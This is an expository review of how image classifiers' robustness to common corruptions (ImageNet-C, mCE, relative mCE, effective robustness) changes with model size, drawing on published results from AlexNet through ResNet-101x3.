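# Corruption error as image classifiers grow in parameter count

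## What corruption error measures, and when a larger model counts as more robust

Image classification is the task of giving a picture one label from a fixed list. Its best-known test is ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with about 1.3 million images for training and 50,000 validation images for testing. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered validation images that a model labels correctly with its first guess, and clean error is the share it labels incorrectly.

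Cameras in daily use often produce worse pictures than these. *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) mentions fog and low light for autonomous vehicles, and differences between scanners in medical imaging. Classifiers make many more mistakes on such pictures. The largest classifiers have grown from tens of millions of parameters to tens of billions, which raises the question of whether growth alone removes this weakness.

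A parameter is a learned weight in a neural network, and the parameter count is the usual measure of a model's size. Most classifiers are either convolutional networks or vision transformers. A convolutional network, such as AlexNet (2012) or a member of the ResNet family (2015), slides small filters across the image in successive layers, so that early layers respond to edges and textures and later ones to whole objects. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and uses a mechanism called attention to mix information between all the patches at every layer.

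Parameter count is a poor predictor of error across different designs. AlexNet has about 60 million parameters and mislabels 43.5% of the clean validation images, while ResNet-50 has about 25 million and mislabels 23.9%. The effect of size is easier to judge within a scaling family, a set of models with the same design and training recipe that differ mainly in size.

### ImageNet-C

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 types of corruption to the validation images. The types fall into four groups:

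- noise: Gaussian noise, as in low light; shot noise, from the discrete nature of light; impulse noise, a coloured version of salt-and-pepper noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, camera motion, zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog, changes of brightness
- digital: changes of contrast, elastic stretching of small regions, pixelation, JPEG compression

Each of the 15 corruption types comes at five severities, from negligible to severe. That makes 75 altered copies of the validation set, or 3.75 million images. Where possible, the software varies the corruption between images, so the fog pattern, for example, differs from one image to the next. The files are lightly compressed JPEGs, so an image with Gaussian noise also has slight compression damage.

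ImageNet-C measures average performance by testing every model on the same corruptions, which were chosen without regard to any particular model. An adversarial test instead searches for the small change that most harms one model. Corruption accuracy is the share of corrupted images that a model labels correctly, averaged over corruption types and severities.

Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to test models on corruptions absent from their training data, so they ask researchers not to train on the 15 types, and to say so clearly if they do. Researchers may train on ImageNet and any additional data, using standard augmentation (random alterations of the training images, such as cropping and mirroring) and even other distortions such as uniform noise. The benchmark also provides four extra corruptions for tuning, one per group: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation. The freedom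 to add data matters for large models because critics can object that web training images already include blurred and compressed pictures.

### Corruption error, mCE and relative mCE

Some corruptions are harder than others. AlexNet mislabels 92.3% of images with impulse noise but only 56.5% of those with altered brightness. To put the types on a common footing, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's error on each type by AlexNet's error on the same type. If $E_{s,c}$ is the share of images that the model mislabels under corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the corruption error is

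$$\mathrm{CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

and the mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 values. Papers usually print it as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by construction, and lower is better.

The table below uses ResNet-50 as an example. The middle columns show the published values, and the last column shows their product, which is ResNet-50's ordinary error rate.

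| Corruption | AlexNet error (%) | ResNet-50 CE | ResNet-50 error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 88.6 | 80 | 71 |
| Shot noise | 89.4 | 82 | 73 |
| Impulse noise | 92.3 | 83 | 77 |
| Defocus blur | 82.0 | 75 | 62 |
| Glass blur | 82.6 | 89 | 74 |
| Motion blur | 78.6 | 78 | 61 |
| Zoom blur | 79.8 | 80 | 64 |
| Snow | 86.7 | 78 | 68 |
| Frost | 82.7 | 75 | 62 |
| Fog | 81.9 | 66 | 54 |
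| Brightness | 56.5 | 57 | 32 |
| Contrast | 85.3 | 71 | 61 |
| Elastic | 64.6 | 85 | 55 |
| Pixelation | 71.8 | 77 | 55 |
| JPEG | 60.7 | 77 | 47 |

The 15 corruption errors average 76.9. Hendrycks and Dietterich report an mCE of 76.7, and the small difference comes from rounding. The last column averages 61%, so ResNet-50 gets about 61% of the corrupted images wrong, not 77% as its mCE might suggest. Its corruption accuracy is therefore about 39%, and Yang and colleagues measured 39.2% for a ResNet-50 of their own.

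Dividing by AlexNet's errors also gives the corruption types unequal weight. Reducing the error on brightness by one percentage point lowers that type's corruption error by 1.8 points, while the same reduction on impulse noise lowers its corruption error by 1.1. A model that improves mostly on the easy types will therefore look slightly better in mCE than in plain corruption accuracy.

The relative mCE concerns the damage that corruption does on top of a model's ordinary mistakes. It subtracts clean error from both halves of the fraction before averaging over the 15 types:

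$$\mathrm{Relative\ CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E_{s,c}-E_{\mathrm{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}-E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{\mathrm{clean}}\right)}$$

Under Gaussian noise, ResNet-50's error rises 47.0 points, from 23.9% to about 70.9%. AlexNet's rises 45.1 points, from 43.5% to 88.6%. The ratio of ResNet-50's rise to AlexNet's is 1.04. Over all 15 corruption types, ResNet-50 has a relative mCE of 105.0, so by this measure it degrades slightly more than AlexNet, although its mCE is almost a quarter lower. Hendrycks and Dietterich also found a lower mCE with a higher relative mCE in several other architectures of the time.

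A small AlexNet loss inflates relative corruption error because it is the denominator. On JPEG compression, AlexNet loses only 17 points, so ResNet-50's loss of about 23 points gives it a relative corruption error of 132.

Averages over severity can also mislead. In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to produce 14 gradual changes of weather and style, each at five levels, and tested more than 40 classifiers on them. The ranking of the models depended on both the kind of change and its strength. One model may start to fail in light snow and another only in heavy snow, and a single mean over five severities does not show this difference.

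Papers also use the name mCE for different quantities. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness* allows baselines other than AlexNet, including an imaginary classifier that is always wrong. *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random Lp-norm Corruptions* (2023) uses that baseline, so its mCE is a plain average of error rates, taken over 19 corruptions including the four spare ones. With the same baseline and the usual 15 corruptions, ResNet-50 would score 61 instead of 77. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) reports both the plain average and the mCE relative to AlexNet, and notes that researchers have used slightly different pipelines to produce the corrupted images. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) lists AlexNet's errors to six decimals, which allows conversion between the two measures. Comparing figures from different papers therefore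 requires checking the baseline, the set of corruptions and the image files.

### The clean-accuracy trend and effective robustness

A better classifier makes fewer mistakes on all kinds of images, including corrupted ones. To tell whether a model has gained more than this general improvement, we need to know what corruption accuracy to expect from its clean accuracy. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, estimated this from other models. They plotted many models' accuracy on altered or newly collected images against their accuracy on ordinary images, and fitted a line. A line fitted this way is the clean-accuracy trend. Later testbeds repeated the fit with hundreds of models.

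The height of a model above the line is its effective robustness,

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{shifted}}(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{clean}}(f)\big)$$

where $\beta(x)$ is the shifted accuracy that the trend predicts for a model with clean accuracy $x$. A model on the line has an effective robustness of zero.

*Interpreting CLIP* (2023) explains how to compute effective robustness from a pool of reference models trained on ImageNet. The method applies the logit transform, $\mathrm{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, to each model's clean and shifted accuracies, then fits an ordinary straight line with slope $w$ and intercept $b$. To predict a new model's shifted accuracy, it multiplies the logit of the model's clean accuracy by $w$, adds $b$, and converts the result back into an accuracy. Effective robustness is the measured shifted accuracy minus this prediction, in percentage points.

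Researchers transform the accuracies because a straight line on ordinary axes eventually leaves the range from 0 to 100%. Equal gains in accuracy also remove different shares of the errors. Going from 50% to 51% removes one mistake in fifty, while going from 98% to 99% removes half. Researchers use either the logit or the probit, which is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Both stretch the scale at its two ends, and they have nearly the same shape.

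For the probit there is also a theoretical reason. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, consider two classes, labelled +1 and −1, whose examples scatter with standard deviation $\sigma$ around the points $\mu$ and $-\mu$ in a space of $d$ dimensions. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ is right with probability $\Phi\big(\theta^{\top}\mu/(\sigma\lVert\theta\rVert)\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Now let the test data change: the distance between the classes shrinks by a factor $\alpha$, the scatter grows by a factor $\gamma$, and the class centres move by an amount $\beta_0$ in a random direction $\Delta$. Substituting the new values gives

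$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{shifted}})=\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{clean}})+\frac{\beta_0}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta^{\top}\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}$$

When the dimension $d$ is large, a random direction is almost at right angles to any fixed one, so the last term shrinks as $1/\sqrt{d}$. The remaining terms give a straight line of slope $\alpha/\gamma$ for both good and bad classifiers.

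The argument depends on the classifier having no knowledge of $\Delta$. Miller and colleagues point out that pretraining on other data could supply this knowledge and lift a model above the line. The line also fits poorly when the added noise has a different structure from the data. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, they found an $R^2$ of 0.44 for plain Gaussian noise and 0.93 for noise with the same covariance as the images. Individual corruptions followed a line more closely on ImageNet-C than on the CIFAR-10 version.

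A good fit is weaker evidence for the theory than it looks. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) reports an $R^2$ of 0.988 for ImageNet models on ordinary axes. Probit axes raise it to about 0.997, but a line made of two straight pieces fits equally well. The paper also shows that trends that look straight on probit axes arise under quite general conditions. The choice of curve hardly matters when judging a single model in the middle of the accuracy range, but it determines the prediction for very accurate models, where there are few reference models.

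The comparison also depends on which models are used to fit the line. Taori and colleagues use only standard models, which are trained on ImageNet alone and without special robustness training. Large models are often trained on other data, and for them ImageNet accuracy may not belong on the horizontal axis. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) plots models trained on ImageNet and models trained on YFCC, a collection of web photographs, against accuracy on each of the two sources.

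### Three baselines for "more robust"

A paper may call a larger model more robust in one of three senses. The model may have a lower mCE, which compares its errors with AlexNet's. It may lose fewer points of accuracy to corruption, or have a lower relative mCE, both of which are measured from its own clean accuracy. Or its accuracy on corrupted images may be further above what the trend across models predicts from its clean accuracy.

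Taori and colleagues describe two models whose robustness ranking depends on the criterion. The first scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one, while the second scores 90% and 76%. The second makes fewer mistakes on the shifted images, but its accuracy drops by 14 points and the first model's by only 5, so they would call the first model more robust.

A shrinking drop in accuracy doesn't prove special robustness either. A trend of slope 1 on logit axes means that corruption divides the odds of a correct answer by a constant. If the trend passes through 80% clean and 50% corrupted accuracy, the odds fall from 4:1 to 1:1, so the constant is four. On this trend, a model with 90% clean accuracy goes from odds of 9:1 to 2.25:1, or 69% corrupted accuracy. Its drop is 21 points instead of 30, even though it is exactly as robust as the trend predicts.

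The drop can also grow along the same line. A model with 50% clean accuracy has 20% corrupted accuracy, a loss of 30 points. The loss peaks at 33 points when clean accuracy is 67%, then shrinks to 12 points at 95%. Whether larger models appear to degrade more or less gracefully than smaller ones may therefore depend only on the range of clean accuracy they cover. This alone could explain part of the contrast between older and recent results, since AlexNet had 56.5% clean accuracy and current models have close to 90%.

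The table applies the three criteria to invented pairs of models. It uses this line as the trend and plain corruption error instead of mCE.

| Smaller model (clean / corrupted accuracy, %) | Larger model (clean / corrupted accuracy, %) | Corruption error (%) | Drop (points) | Larger model's distance from trend (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 / 50 | 90 / 69 | 50 → 31 | 30 → 21 | 0 |
| 80 / 50 | 90 / 65 | 50 → 35 | 30 → 25 | −4 |
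| 50 / 20 | 67 / 35 | 80 → 65 | 30 → 32 | +1 |

In the middle row, the model's corruption error and drop both improve, but the model falls below the trend. In the bottom row, the model rises above the trend, but its drop grows.

All of these criteria are valid, but they suit different purposes. Someone choosing a classifier for a foggy harbour needs the one with the fewest errors in fog, whatever the reason for its success. Effective robustness is a poor guide to that choice, because a model can lie well above the trend line and still have low accuracy on shifted data, as Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) stress in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*. On the trend above, a model with 60% clean and 35% corrupted accuracy has an effective robustness of almost 8 points, but it is less accurate on both clean and corrupted images than the ordinary model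 at 80% and 50%. The trend is useful for finding out whether a change to a model has done anything beyond making it more accurate.

### A weak and a strong form of the claim

The weak form of the claim that robustness arrives by default with scale is that corruption error falls as models grow, and the strong form is that it falls faster than the trend in clean accuracy predicts. In both forms, "by default" means that nobody has to take special measures against corruption.

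The weak form would follow from rising clean accuracy alone, as long as the trend slopes upwards. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) offers a recent version of it. The study averages failure rates over six kinds of test, ImageNet-C among them, and fits the line

$$\text{failure rate (\%)}=141.18-13.39\,\log_{10}(\text{parameters})$$

Each tenfold increase in parameter count lowers corruption error by 13.4 points. The formula cannot hold indefinitely, since it reaches zero error at about 35 billion parameters, and it does not account for clean accuracy. The study finds that models of similar size cluster together despite different training objectives, and suggests that capacity may matter more than the training approach. But its models range from ResNet-50 to DINOv2-G, a transformer trained on far more images, so model size and training data increase together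 over much of the range.

Under the strong form, the trend can hide some of the effect of size. More accurate standard models tend to be larger, so a line fitted through them already includes what size usually contributes. A large model that lands on the line may owe some of its corruption accuracy to its size, in the same proportion as the reference models do. The cleanest test compares models from one scaling family and holds everything else fixed.

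### What else changes as models grow

That condition is hard to meet, because builders of larger models rarely change the parameter count alone.

Larger models are usually trained on more data as well. Taori and colleagues averaged accuracy over their own set of 38 corruptions. A ResNeXt-101 trained on ImageNet classified 49.7% of corrupted images correctly, and the same architecture pretrained on a billion Instagram images reached 60.8%, a gain of 11 points with no added parameters. The source of the data may matter more than the amount. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) reports that a larger training set from the same source raises accuracy without affecting effective robustness. That finding concerns newly collected photographs and may not carry over to ImageNet-C.

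Training length is a less obvious influence. Yang and colleagues found that a ResNet's early-layer features for clean and corrupted versions of the same images grew less alike as training went on. Freezing the early layers of a ResNet-50 partway through training raised its corruption accuracy from 39.2% to 42.5%, and resetting them to an earlier state gave 43.1%. With strong augmentation added, the figure was 46.5%. None of these changes altered the model's size. Miller and colleagues, however, found that longer training on CIFAR-10 moved models along the trend rather than off it, both under fog and on a newly collected test set. Both results can hold, because early layers may lose some stability while the network as a whole gains accuracy on both clean and corrupted images. The stopping point also matters for pretrained models. Andreassen and colleagues found that effective robustness on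 a re-collected ImageNet test set rose during fine-tuning (further training on the target task) and vanished by the end. The peak was higher for models with more parameters.

Larger models often use higher-resolution images. The EfficientNet family raises input resolution together with depth and width, so any two of its members differ in more than parameter count. Higher resolution can raise clean accuracy while lowering corruption accuracy. Taori and colleagues list a ResNet-50 with 78.6% clean and 44.7% corruption accuracy, and a version adapted to a higher test resolution with 79.7% and 43.4%.

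Vision transformers also differ in patch size. An image of 224 by 224 pixels divides into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, or 256 patches of 14 by 14. The largest transformers often use smaller patches, which give the model finer detail and require more computation per image, with almost the same parameter count.

Augmentation probably confuses comparisons on ImageNet-C more than anything else, because it can resemble the test corruptions without breaking the rule against training on them. In Taori and colleagues' measurements, AugMix, which blends several random distortions of each training image, raises ResNet-50's corruption accuracy from 41.6% to 50.8%. ResNet-152, a much deeper network of the same design, reaches 47.8% without AugMix. Large models tend to get more augmentation because they overfit more easily, and this can create or hide an effect of size. From EfficientNet-B5 to the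 larger B7, corruption accuracy rises by half a point when both models train with the augmentation policy AutoAugment, and by almost six points when both use another policy, RandAugment.

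## From AlexNet to ResNeXt-101: the first measurements

Hendrycks and Dietterich published the first ImageNet-C results in 2019. They tested well-known convolutional networks from 2012 to 2017, all trained only on ImageNet, so differences in training data do not affect the comparison. The largest had about 140 million parameters, which is small by today's standards. The results contain evidence both for and against the idea that larger networks are more robust.

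### AlexNet to ResNet-50

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, clean error fell from 43.5% to 23.9% and mCE fell from 100 to 76.7, but relative mCE rose from 100 to 105.0. Relative mCE was also above 100 for the networks in between, at 103.9 for ResNet-18 and 123.3 for VGG-11, a plain stack of convolutional layers from 2014.

Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that better accuracy explained most of the progress on corrupted images, and that "corruption robustness in itself has barely changed". On average, ResNet-50 lost about 37 points of accuracy to corruption, slightly more than AlexNet's 35, though it should have lost less if the networks had learned to cope with corruption itself. ResNet-50 lost less than AlexNet on five of the 15 corruption types (brightness, fog, contrast, frost and defocus blur) and more on the other ten, with the largest gap on elastic stretching.

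The size of the drop in accuracy is a doubtful guide because it can grow or shrink along the clean-accuracy trend, so comparing odds is fairer. AlexNet's published errors average 78.9% over the 15 corruption types, for an accuracy of 21.1%. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) measured an accuracy of 39.2% for ResNet-50 in *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*. Corruption therefore cuts the odds of a correct answer from 1.30 to 0.27 for AlexNet and from 3.18 to 0.64 for ResNet-50. Both fall by a factor of about 4.9, which puts the two networks on the same trend of slope 1 in log odds, so the 2019 conclusion also holds under this measure.

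It is a conclusion about progress in design, though, and not about size. ResNet-50 has fewer than half of AlexNet's parameters.

### Two families in which the larger network did better

In the same paper, Hendrycks and Dietterich also tested two sizes each of two newer designs, DenseNet and ResNeXt. In a DenseNet, each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block. A ResNeXt splits each block into many parallel paths and adds up their results. In both families, the larger network had a lower mCE and a lower relative mCE.

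The table below lists these pairs alongside the older networks. The parameter counts come mainly from *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (2020). Most of the corruption accuracies are estimates that assume an average corruption error of 0.79 times the mCE, the ratio in all six networks that Benz and colleagues tested. The last column is the factor by which corruption divides the odds of a correct answer. A lower factor means more robustness relative to a trend of slope 1.

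| Network | Parameters (millions) | Clean error (%) | mCE | Relative mCE | Corruption accuracy (%) | Odds divided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 60 | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 21 | 4.9 |
| VGG-11 | 133 | 31.0 | 93.5 | 123.3 | 26 | 6.3 |
| VGG-19 | 144 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 122.9 | 30 | 6.2 |
| ResNet-18 | 12 | 30.2 | 84.7 | 103.9 | 33 | 4.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 26 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 | 39 | 4.9 |
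| DenseNet-121 | 8 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 | 42 | 4.0 |
| DenseNet-161 | 29 | 22.9 | 66.4 | 84.6 | 48 | 3.7 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 25 | 22.9 | 68.2 | 88.6 | 46 | 4.0 |
| ResNeXt-101 | up to 88 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 | 51 | 3.7 |

The parameter count for ResNeXt-101 is uncertain because the network comes in several widths and Hendrycks and Dietterich do not specify which one they used. A wide version, 32×8d, has 88 million parameters.

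### Did robustness outpace accuracy?

Hendrycks and Dietterich write that the robustness gains of these larger networks "substantially outpace their accuracy gains". The difference looks clear in the raw numbers. From DenseNet-121 to DenseNet-161, mCE fell by 7.0 points and clean error by 2.7. From ResNeXt-50 to ResNeXt-101, mCE fell by 6.0 points and clean error by 1.9.

Clean error and mCE are in different units, however, because mCE measures errors as a percentage of AlexNet's. Dividing clean error by AlexNet's 43.5% gives falls of 6.2 points in the DenseNet pair and 4.4 in the ResNeXt pair, which are much closer to the falls in mCE. Relative to the smaller network, the two measures fall by similar proportions. DenseNet-161's clean error is 10.5% lower than DenseNet-121's, and its mCE is 9.5% lower. For the ResNeXt pair, the reductions are 8.3% and 8.8%.

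The clean-accuracy trend puts the answer between these extremes. If corruption divided DenseNet-161's odds of a correct classification by the same factor as DenseNet-121's, its corruption accuracy would be about 45.5%, but the measured value is 47.6%. For ResNeXt-101, the same calculation predicts about 49%, against an estimated 51%. Each larger network beats its prediction by about two points, and gains in clean accuracy account for roughly three-fifths of the improvement in corruption accuracy. This result supports the strong form of the claim about scale, although "substantially" overstates the effect.

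Even the two points depend on the slope. A trend with a slope of 1.6 or 1.7 would fully account for both pairs. AlexNet and ResNet-50 suggest a slope very close to 1, but two old networks are weak evidence for a trend.

The older families show no such gain. ResNet-50 has twice the parameters of ResNet-18, but its corruption accuracy is about one point below what ResNet-18's odds predict. VGG-19's corruption accuracy almost exactly matches the prediction from VGG-11, but that pair hardly tests the effect of size because the parameter counts differ by only 8%.

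*Improving robustness against common corruptions* gives firmer support, with results for three ResNets trained with SimCLRv2, which trains first on unlabelled ImageNet images and then fine-tunes with the labels. mCE fell from 72.4 for ResNet-50 to 66.6 for ResNet-101 and 63.7 for ResNet-152, while clean accuracy rose from 75.6% to 77.5% and 78.6%. By the same conversion as before, corruption divides the odds by 4.2, 3.8 and 3.7. The largest network is nearly three points above the prediction from the smallest.

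### Comparisons at equal clean error

Comparing networks with the same clean error avoids any assumption about the slope. ResNeXt-50 and DenseNet-161 both have a clean error of 22.9%, and their mCEs are 68.2 and 66.4. They are also nearly the same size, so a change of design can shift mCE by almost two points at about the same accuracy and size. The comparison does not test the effect of parameter count.

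A better test compares networks of very different sizes. Adding batch normalization (a step that rescales a network's internal signals to a standard mean and spread) to VGG-19 lowers its clean error to 25.8%, almost the same as DenseNet-121's 25.6%. This VGG-19 has 18 times as many parameters as DenseNet-121, yet its mCE is 81.6, compared with 73.4 for DenseNet-121. A larger network can therefore be much less robust than a smaller one of a different design.

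The smaller DenseNet and ResNeXt models had most of the larger ones' advantage over the older networks. DenseNet-121, with only 8 million parameters, and ResNeXt-50 lie about five points above the trend set by AlexNet and ResNet-50, and their larger versions lie about seven points above it.

Hendrycks and Dietterich also tested smaller networks called CondenseNets, which are relatives of DenseNet with many connections pruned away. One had a clean error of 26.3% and an mCE of 80.8, and a more heavily pruned one had 28.9% and 84.6. Hendrycks and Dietterich judged both less robust than larger models of similar accuracy. This is true compared with DenseNet-121, but the much larger VGG-19 with batch normalization has a slightly higher mCE than the less pruned CondenseNet, despite having a lower clean error.

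None of this rules out an average benefit from size. *Improving robustness against common corruptions* plots 25 architectures from torchvision, a public library of trained networks, and reports that larger ones generally have lower mCE. But the architectures differ in design as well as size, so this correlation cannot show the effect of adding parameters within one design.

### The limits of two-model families

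Comparing two networks from one family shows whether robustness rises or falls with size while the general design stays fixed. The DenseNets and ResNeXts agree on the direction, which makes a coincidence less likely. But any two points fit a straight line, so a pair can't show whether gains slow down at larger sizes. Corruption accuracy rises at a rate of about 10 points per tenfold increase in parameters between the two DenseNets, and about 18 between ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. Extrapolating either rate to billions of parameters would be guesswork.

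Comparing two networks also cannot separate the effect of parameter count from the effects of depth and width, since all three usually grow together. With only one trained network per size, ordinary variation between training runs could account for part of the difference in corruption error.

Two ResNeXt-101 networks with nearly the same accuracy differ by 4.5 points of mCE, three-quarters of the gain attributed to the step from ResNeXt-50 to ResNeXt-101. The ResNeXt-101 in the 2019 study had a clean error of 21.0% and an mCE of 62.2. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) reports a clean error of 20.7% and an mCE of 66.7 for a ResNeXt-101 32×8d. Differences in width or training may explain the gap in mCE.

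Hendrycks and Dietterich suggest that larger networks may resist corruption better because extra capacity and redundancy make them more stable, but they did not test this. Later work points to another possible reason, which involves batch normalization. A network normally rescales its signals using averages recorded on clean training images, and these no longer fit when the input is corrupted. *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* recalculates the averages on corrupted images. For the SimCLRv2 networks, this lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 72.4 to 68.0 but raised ResNet-152's slightly, from 63.7 to 64.2. The gap between them shrank from 8.7 points to 3.8, so more than half of the larger network's advantage may have come from being less affected by outdated averages. But when Benz and colleagues made a similar correction to ordinary ResNets, ResNet-50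 kept its whole lead over ResNet-18.

### Larger ResNets in 2020

Hendrycks and colleagues returned to model size in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, a study of several kinds of change in test images. Its appendix gives ImageNet-C results for larger networks, again trained only on ImageNet. They also trained three ResNets, one with 500 layers, in a different codebase and reported only their mCE.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Clean error (%) | mCE |
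|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 25.5 | 23.9 | 76.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 60 | 21.7 | 69.3 |
| ResNeXt-101 32×8d | 88 | 20.7 | 66.7 |
| ResNet-50, other codebase | 25.5 | not given | 80.6 |
| ResNet-152, other codebase | 60 | not given | 74.0 |
| ResNet-500, other codebase | not given | not given | 68.5 |

The step from ResNet-50 to ResNet-152 lowered the corruption error on all 15 types, by amounts ranging from 4 points on fog and contrast to 12 on motion blur and JPEG compression. Corruption accuracy rose from 39% to about 45%, while the odds calculation predicts 42%, so clean accuracy explains about half of the gain. Hendrycks and colleagues make the stronger claim that larger models improve robustness "far beyond the degree predicted" by their accuracy on ordinary images.

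In the other codebase, mCE fell by 6.6 points from ResNet-50 to ResNet-152 and by another 5.5 from ResNet-152 to ResNet-500. Each step roughly triples the number of layers, so the gain per tripling shrinks only a little. Without clean error rates, these figures support only the weak form of the claim. The two ResNet-50s differ by 3.9 points of mCE, which again shows how much training matters.

A larger network also made fewer errors on photographs with real blur. Hendrycks and colleagues collected 1,000 blurry images from Flickr, covering 100 ImageNet classes. ResNet-50 mislabelled 58.7% of them and ResNet-152 mislabelled 54.3%. With so few images, sampling error is about 1.6 points for each network, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size.

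Augmentation had a much larger effect than any of these increases in size. Hendrycks and colleagues combined AugMix with DeepAugment, which distorts training images by passing them through an image-processing network with deliberately altered weights. This lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 53.6, while its clean error rose slightly, to 24.2%. The same training lowered the mCE of ResNeXt-101 32×8d from 66.7 to 44.5. ResNeXt-101's mCE was 10.0 points lower than ResNet-50's without the augmentation and 9.1 points lower with it, so the gains from size and augmentation were nearly independent. ResNet-50 with augmentation also had a much lower mCE than ResNeXt-101 without it, though ResNeXt-101 has more than three times as many parameters.

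## Convolutional networks with size, data and training time varied

The early ImageNet-C measurements compared networks that were all trained on the same 1.3 million images. A larger network may need more images, or more training, before its extra parameters help much. Djolonga, Yung and colleagues varied size, data and training time separately in *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020).

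### Two ResNets on a grid of data and training time

The smaller network was ResNet-50, and the larger was ResNet-101x3, which has 101 layers instead of 50, each three times as wide. Tripling the width multiplies the weights in most layers by nine, because three times as many inputs connect to three times as many outputs. ResNet-101x3 therefore has about 390 million parameters, roughly 15 times as many as ResNet-50.

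Djolonga and colleagues pretrained both networks on ImageNet-21k, a larger relative of ImageNet with about 13 million images. They used subsets of five sizes, from 1.28 million images up to the full set, and five training lengths, from about 112,000 to 1.12 million steps. Each step updates the weights once, using 1,024 images. The shortest training on the smallest subset and the longest training on the full set both make about 90 passes through the data. They repeated the experiment on subsets of JFT, a Google collection of about 300 million images.

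They then fine-tuned every network on ImageNet with the same recipe, at 384 by 384 pixels. The only augmentation during pretraining was random cropping and mirroring. Networks in the same cell of the grid therefore differ in size but share their data, training length, augmentation and resolution. This removes most of the confounding in other comparisons, although depth and width still grow together.

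The results are relative reductions in error, so a fall from 50% to 40% counts as a 20% reduction. For ImageNet-C, Djolonga and colleagues weight the errors by AlexNet's, as in mCE.

### Size and data reinforce each other

Djolonga and colleagues conclude that ResNet-101x3 makes 5 to 20% fewer errors than the smaller ResNet-50 across several kinds of shifted test images. The reductions on ImageNet-C, shown in the table, vary more widely, from 3% to 31%.

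| Training steps | ImageNet-21k, 1M images (%) | 5M (%) | 13M (%) | JFT, 1M images (%) | 5M (%) | 13M (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112,000 | 8.0 | 18.7 | 22.1 | 12.8 | 16.3 | 18.5 |
| 457,000 | 11.4 | 19.8 | 30.5 | 14.3 | 20.7 | 23.2 |
| 1,120,000 | 4.2 | 3.1 | 28.2 | 15.9 | 21.5 | 27.2 |

The larger network did better in all 18 cells. Its lead was smallest with little data and grew in most cells as the data increased.

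More data and longer training also reduced errors when model size stayed fixed. For ResNet-101x3, Djolonga and colleagues report 20 to 30% fewer errors after going from 1 million images and the shortest training to 13 million images and the longest training. On ImageNet-C the reduction was 38.7%, the largest on any of their tests.

The next table combines the two sets of published percentages for ImageNet-21k to put both networks on one scale. On that scale, 100 is ResNet-101x3's ImageNet-C error with the least data and training.

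| Training steps | ResNet-50, 1M images | 5M | 13M | ResNet-101x3, 1M images | 5M | 13M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112,000 | 109 | 97 | 95 | 100 | 79 | 74 |
| 457,000 | 105 | 88 | 92 | 93 | 71 | 64 |
| 1,120,000 | 104 | 87 | 85 | 100 | 84 | 61 |

With the least data and training, replacing ResNet-50 with the larger network lowers the error by 8%. Giving ResNet-50 the most data and training instead lowers it by 21%. If the two effects were independent, both changes together would lower the error by about 28%, but the actual reduction is 44%. On JFT, the same calculation gives 40%, and the actual reduction is 50%. Extra parameters therefore help more when there is more training data, so the measured effect of size depends on the training set.

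Small differences in the table may be due to chance. At 457,000 steps, for example, ResNet-50 did slightly worse with 13 million images than with 5 million.

### Training the larger network for too long

Lengthening training on 5 million ImageNet-21k images from 457,000 to 1.12 million steps raised ResNet-101x3's ImageNet-C error by 19% and slightly lowered ResNet-50's. ResNet-101x3, the larger network, had 19.8% lower error than ResNet-50 after the shorter training but only 3.1% lower error after the longer training.

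Djolonga and colleagues suspect overfitting, in which a network fits its training images too closely and does worse on new ones. A larger network can memorise more, which would explain why only ResNet-101x3 got worse. However, the number of repetitions isn't the whole explanation. The longest training run passed through the 5-million-image subset about 220 times and made results worse, while training for 457,000 steps on the smallest subset took more than 350 passes and still lowered the error.

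When trained on the full ImageNet-21k set, ResNet-101x3 had its lowest ImageNet-C error after the longest training. The same was true on JFT at all three data sizes, and with 5 million images the error fell by about another 5% after 457,000 steps. The best training length therefore depends on the network and the data, and using a single length can make a larger network look less robust than it could be.

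### Gains on corrupted and on newly collected photographs

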